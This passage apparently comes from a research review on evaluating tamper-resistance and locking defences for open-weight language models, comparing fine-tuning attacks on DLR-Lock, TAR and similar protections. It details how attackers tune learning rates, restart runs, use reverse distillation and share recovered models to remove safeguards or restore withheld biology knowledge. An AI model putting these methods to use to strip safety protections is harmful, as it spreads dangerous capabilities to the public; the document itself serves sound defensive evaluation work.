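| Instructions (Alpaca) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 47* | 27* | 17* |
| Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 39* | 17* | 17* |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Source code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 40 | 26 | 27 |
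| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 29 | 21 | 15 |

\* Time for each model to reach its own lowest loss, which is lower for the unlocked model.

The starred figures compare models that stop at different losses, so they are not locking factors. On Alpaca, the smallest locked model needed only twice as many tokens to reach its lowest loss as the unlocked model needed to reach an even lower loss. At equal loss, it needed 5.2 times as many, so the GPU-time ratio would be about 120 instead of 47. By the same calculation, the ratios for the larger models would be about 31 and 25.

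The effect on tokens is modest outside Wikipedia text, and on Alpaca the ratio falls from 5.2 to 1.5 as the models grow from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Wikipedia text shows no such trend, and with the Qwen3 models the ratio there rose from 4.8 at 0.6 billion weights to 10.0 at 1.7 billion. These results are a poor basis for predicting whether the effect would grow or shrink in much larger models.

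Source code gives the cleanest comparison. When both models trained repeatedly on the same 5 million tokens of code, their lowest losses differed by no more than the variation between runs, and the locked model's was slightly lower at the two larger sizes. But the locked models took 20 to 38 times as much GPU time to reach those losses. Someone who looked only at final loss would conclude that the lock had failed completely.

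Because the definition covers every task, the smallest ratio matters most. It is about 15 in GPU time, for film reviews on the largest model, and about 1 in tokens. DLR-Lock's protection across tasks therefore comes from slow training steps, since an attacker needs more tokens only on some kinds of data. Better software can speed up those steps. If compilation helped the largest model as much as it helped Qwen3-0.6B, the GPU-time ratio would fall from about 15 to about 3.

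### Tuning each attack separately

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences by fine-tuning the protected models on the missing biology knowledge at five learning rates. An attack counted as successful if accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%, and each run had at most 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for some of the defences at three of the rates, with final accuracy in brackets where average accuracy stayed below 60%.

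| Model | Rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Random misdirection | 510 (56%) | 40 | 23 |
| Representation noising | 510 (47%) | 40 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 510 (44%) | 223 (57%) | 50 |
| TAR | 510 (31%) | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the ten defences lasted all 510 steps. At the highest, all ten failed, most of them within 70 steps. Testing only the lowest rate would have made seven of the defences look successful.

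Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods withstands ordinary fine-tuning. That is fair for defences meant to keep knowledge out of reach, since the model protected by TAR reached 60% accuracy after 66 steps, which is very little training. But the unprotected model took 10 steps at the same learning rate, so TAR still made the attack more than six times as long. This ratio is very rough because the unprotected model started at 48% accuracy and the TAR model at 29%. Rosati and colleagues also appear to have checked progress only every ten steps, so the unprotected model may have passed 60% well before step 10.

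The comparison also includes one of the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, which lasted longest, at 126 steps. Its architecture and pretraining data differ from Llama's, so it should be compared with the unfiltered model trained alongside it, but Rosati and colleagues give no step counts for that unfiltered model.

A comparison between locked and unlocked models can be unfair even if both use the same learning rate. The locked Qwen3-0.6B diverged at 0.0001 but trained well at a third of that rate, so a test at only the higher rate would have made the lock look unbreakable. Adapters usually need higher rates than full fine-tuning, so a study that compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on locked and unlocked models needs four separate learning-rate sweeps, each wide enough that results get worse at both ends.

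An automated search makes this practical. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability. They measured general ability with 560 questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, while the limit allows a loss of only 4.5 points. Choosing the best of 40 noisy results favours the attacker a little, and some of the chosen models may have lost slightly more ability than their scores showed. Retesting each chosen model on fresh questions would correct for this.

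### Repeated runs and longer training

Averages over runs can hide what an attacker would experience. In the table above, the gradient-difference model took 223 steps on average at the middle rate, with a standard deviation of 248. Two runs that succeeded at about step 80 and one that never succeeded would give these figures, so any single run may not have taken close to 223 steps.

An attacker can restart after a bad run. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then the expected cost of getting one success is

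$$c_{\text{success}}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c_{\text{failure}}$$

With q = 2/3, a successful run takes 80 steps and the attacker can expect half a failed run per success. If failed runs continue to step 510, the expected total is 80 + 255 = 335 steps. If the attacker abandons any run that has not succeeded by step 100, it is 80 + 50 = 130. Three runs are too few to estimate q well, but reporting the success rate and the number of steps for each outcome would be more useful than averaging successful and failed runs together.

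Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the random seed. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Qi and colleagues re-examined representation noising and TAR. Changing the seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

*A Few Steps Further*, a later version of a paper on adaptive attacks, tests what happens when the attacker changes only the length of training. The researchers applied six defences to four models, then attacked both the defended and undefended models with LoRA, using 9,000 harmful examples and three learning rates. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run.

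Harmfulness rose between release and the end of training in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Harmfulness usually rose over about the same range of training tokens in defended and undefended models, so the locking factor in tokens must often have been small.

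This is close to the right design for testing an adapter attack, because the undefended models show what the same adapter can do without a lock. Its main weakness is that each combination was run only once. It also used a schedule planned for 3,375 steps in every run, with the learning rate rising slowly over the first 337. As Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge, success at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't show the least training an attacker would need.

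VAA on Zephyr-7B held up best, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069. But the defended model had already lost much of its general ability before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. The experiment also does not show that the defence would survive an attack longer than three passes through 9,000 examples.

### Small datasets and stopping points

Training for longer doesn't always help an attacker with little data. Sakamoto and colleagues limited the attack on Qwen3-0.6B to 1 million or 5 million tokens of WikiText, repeated over 5,000 training steps. Held-out loss fell during the first pass through the data and then rose, while training loss kept falling, the usual sign of overfitting.

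A sensible attacker would stop when held-out loss was lowest, so the comparison should use each model's loss at that point. Comparing the locked and unlocked models at step 5,000 could reverse the result. On source code, the larger locked models' loss rose more slowly after its minimum than the unlocked models' did, because the locked models were slower both to learn and to overfit. A researcher who uses held-out data to choose the stopping point also needs separate data for the final score.

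The ratio depended on the amount of training data. The unlocked model matched the locked model's lowest loss with 3.0 times fewer tokens when both had 1 million to train on, and with 8.3 times fewer when both had 5 million. With fresh text throughout, the ratio was 4.8. A locking factor measured at one dataset size may therefore not hold at another.

Stopping at the first success can also mistake a chance result for a successful attack. The harmful fine-tuning tests by Rosati and colleagues used only 64 answers per check. With that sample size, a model whose true rate of harmful answers was 55% would exceed their 60% threshold by chance about one time in five, and over five checks it would do so at least once about two thirds of the time. Confirming each apparent success on a larger set of questions would take little extra time.

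Scores near chance can mislead before an attack as well as after it. The models that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained were too weak to answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 1.7-billion-weight model got 1.1% right before locking and 2.0% after. The same unlocked model scored 2.7% in another evaluation, so the increase doesn't show that locking improved its mathematical ability. Only tests on which the unlocked model does well can show whether a lock has damaged it, or how much an attack has recovered.

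### Held-out loss and harmful behaviour

When Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned on BeaverTails, they measured the loss on held-out answers that most annotators had marked unsafe. The locked models' lowest losses were 0.046 to 0.053 higher than the unlocked models'. The researchers point out that this loss doesn't measure how harmful the models' own answers would be, and they leave that test to future work.

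The difference matters because loss gives every token equal weight, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few. Suppose an unsafe answer has 100 tokens. A model gives the first one a probability of 0.001, because it nearly always begins with a refusal instead, and has an average loss of 2 on the other 99. Its average loss over the whole answer is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.001+99\times 2}{100}\approx 2.05$$

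If fine-tuning raises that first probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the model goes from almost always refusing to almost always answering, but the loss falls by only 0.07, to 1.98. A model could get the same reduction by learning the typical length and phrasing of the answers, and still refuse. A gap of 0.05 in loss between locked and unlocked models could therefore mean a large difference in behaviour or none.

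The loss also measures how well the model predicts each token after seeing the real beginning of the unsafe answer, whereas in use the model has to produce that beginning itself. Sakamoto and colleagues had also only pretrained these models, without safety training, so there were probably few refusals to remove. The BeaverTails experiment shows that the lock's general effect on training extends to unsafe text, but it can't show whether the lock would protect a chatbot's safeguards.

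Measuring behaviour directly means scoring answers the model writes, preferably for usefulness as well as compliance. Even then, the choice of test matters. Hossain and colleagues compared changes in their main harmfulness score with changes on three other safety tests and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.71.

An evaluation must measure the attacked model's general ability as well as its harmfulness. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, the harmfulness of a Zephyr model protected by the defence CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. In another, the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B protected by VAA reached 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would prefer the first model, and harmfulness scores alone don't show how much ability each model lost.

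### The cheapest other attack

A lock that withstands an adapter attack may still be weak against another attack. For example, SpecDef made LoRA diverge, but an attacker can remove the defense by multiplying pairs of matrices. Evaluators should therefore compare an adapter attack with the alternative that reaches the same result using the fewest resources.

The main alternative attack on DLR-Lock that Sakamoto and colleagues consider is reverse distillation, in which the attacker trains ordinary MLPs to replace the chains. The attacker repeats the owner's two training phases in the opposite direction and leaves the other weights unchanged. The locked model only supplies outputs for the new model to imitate, so the attacker never runs a backward pass through the chains and avoids the extra memory and slow training steps.

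Of the many splits of work tested between the two phases, the one that reached the best quality range observed with the fewest operations took 7.5 × 10¹⁸, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for locking the model. The first figure is about 50 times the compute used to fine-tune the unlocked model for 5,000 steps, and about a fifth of what a standard rule for efficient pretraining gives for a model this size. The recovered model was still improving at the largest amount of compute tested, so a complete recovery would take more.

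They also gave the attacker the text used for locking, which a real attacker might not have. In separate runs that skipped the first phase and used 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, the recovered model reached a perplexity of 15.2 with that text. With a different collection of web pages, it reached 15.7 when the pages were cleaned and 16.1 when they weren't. Having the locking text clearly helps, but an attacker without it still gets fairly close to the same perplexity.

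Reverse distillation therefore makes little sense for a single task. With one unit defined as the compute used to fine-tune the unlocked model for 5,000 steps, reaching a loss of 2.499 takes about 1.33 units on the locked model and 0.21 on the unlocked one. If the recovered model trains as well as the original, each new task saves about 1.1 units, so it takes about 45 tasks to make up for the 50 units spent on recovery.

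That estimate counts only arithmetic and leaves out running the locked model as a teacher. Based on the compiled GPU timings, and with the teacher included, recovery would save GPU time overall after about 17 tasks. Both figures would rise if the attacker had to train for longer to get a good enough model.

Attackers can easily reach such numbers by sharing a recovered model. If a thousand people each fine-tune the same recovered model once, the recovery adds 0.05 units to each person's 0.21. The lock then multiplies each person's total by about 1.2 instead of 6.4. A locking factor for one attacker working alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the lock protects a popular model whose unlocked copy would spread quickly.

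Sharing an adapter has a more limited effect than sharing a recovered model. Other people can use the adapter immediately without any training, so the effort of producing it hardly matters if many of them want the same capability. But the chains remain in the model, and anyone who wants to teach it something else has to train through them again. A recovered model removes that obstacle for every later task.

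Attackers might also combine the two methods by recovering only some of the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues expect the effort required and the remaining protection to fall between those of no recovery and full recovery, but they didn't test this. The outcome could depend on which chains the attacker recovers. If the attacker recovered the last few and placed the adapters there, the backward pass wouldn't have to cross any unrecovered chains.

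An owner could also try to block distillation. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* proposes training a model so that the ranking of its less likely next tokens carries no useful information, while the model still performs well. Students trained on a scrambled model's outputs did worse than students trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that needs no teacher. Label smoothing is a good control because the comparison shows that imitating the scrambled model gained the attacker nothing. The result may not hold for reverse distillation, which can also copy what happens inside each block.

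A sound test of an adapter attack needs several comparisons, including the fresh-model control used for keyed locks:

| Comparison | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same adapter on the unlocked baseline | Blaming the lock for the adapter's own limits |
| The best LoRA and full fine-tuning runs on each model, tuned separately | Taking badly chosen settings for resistance |
| A fresh model trained on the attacker's data | Taking new learning for recovery of the locked model |
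| Several runs, continued well beyond the first budget | Taking an unlucky run or a delay for lasting protection |
| Scored answers and tests of general ability well above chance | Taking lower loss or a broken model for a successful attack |
| The cheapest other attack, with its cost shared among users | Taking the failure of adapters for the security of the lock |
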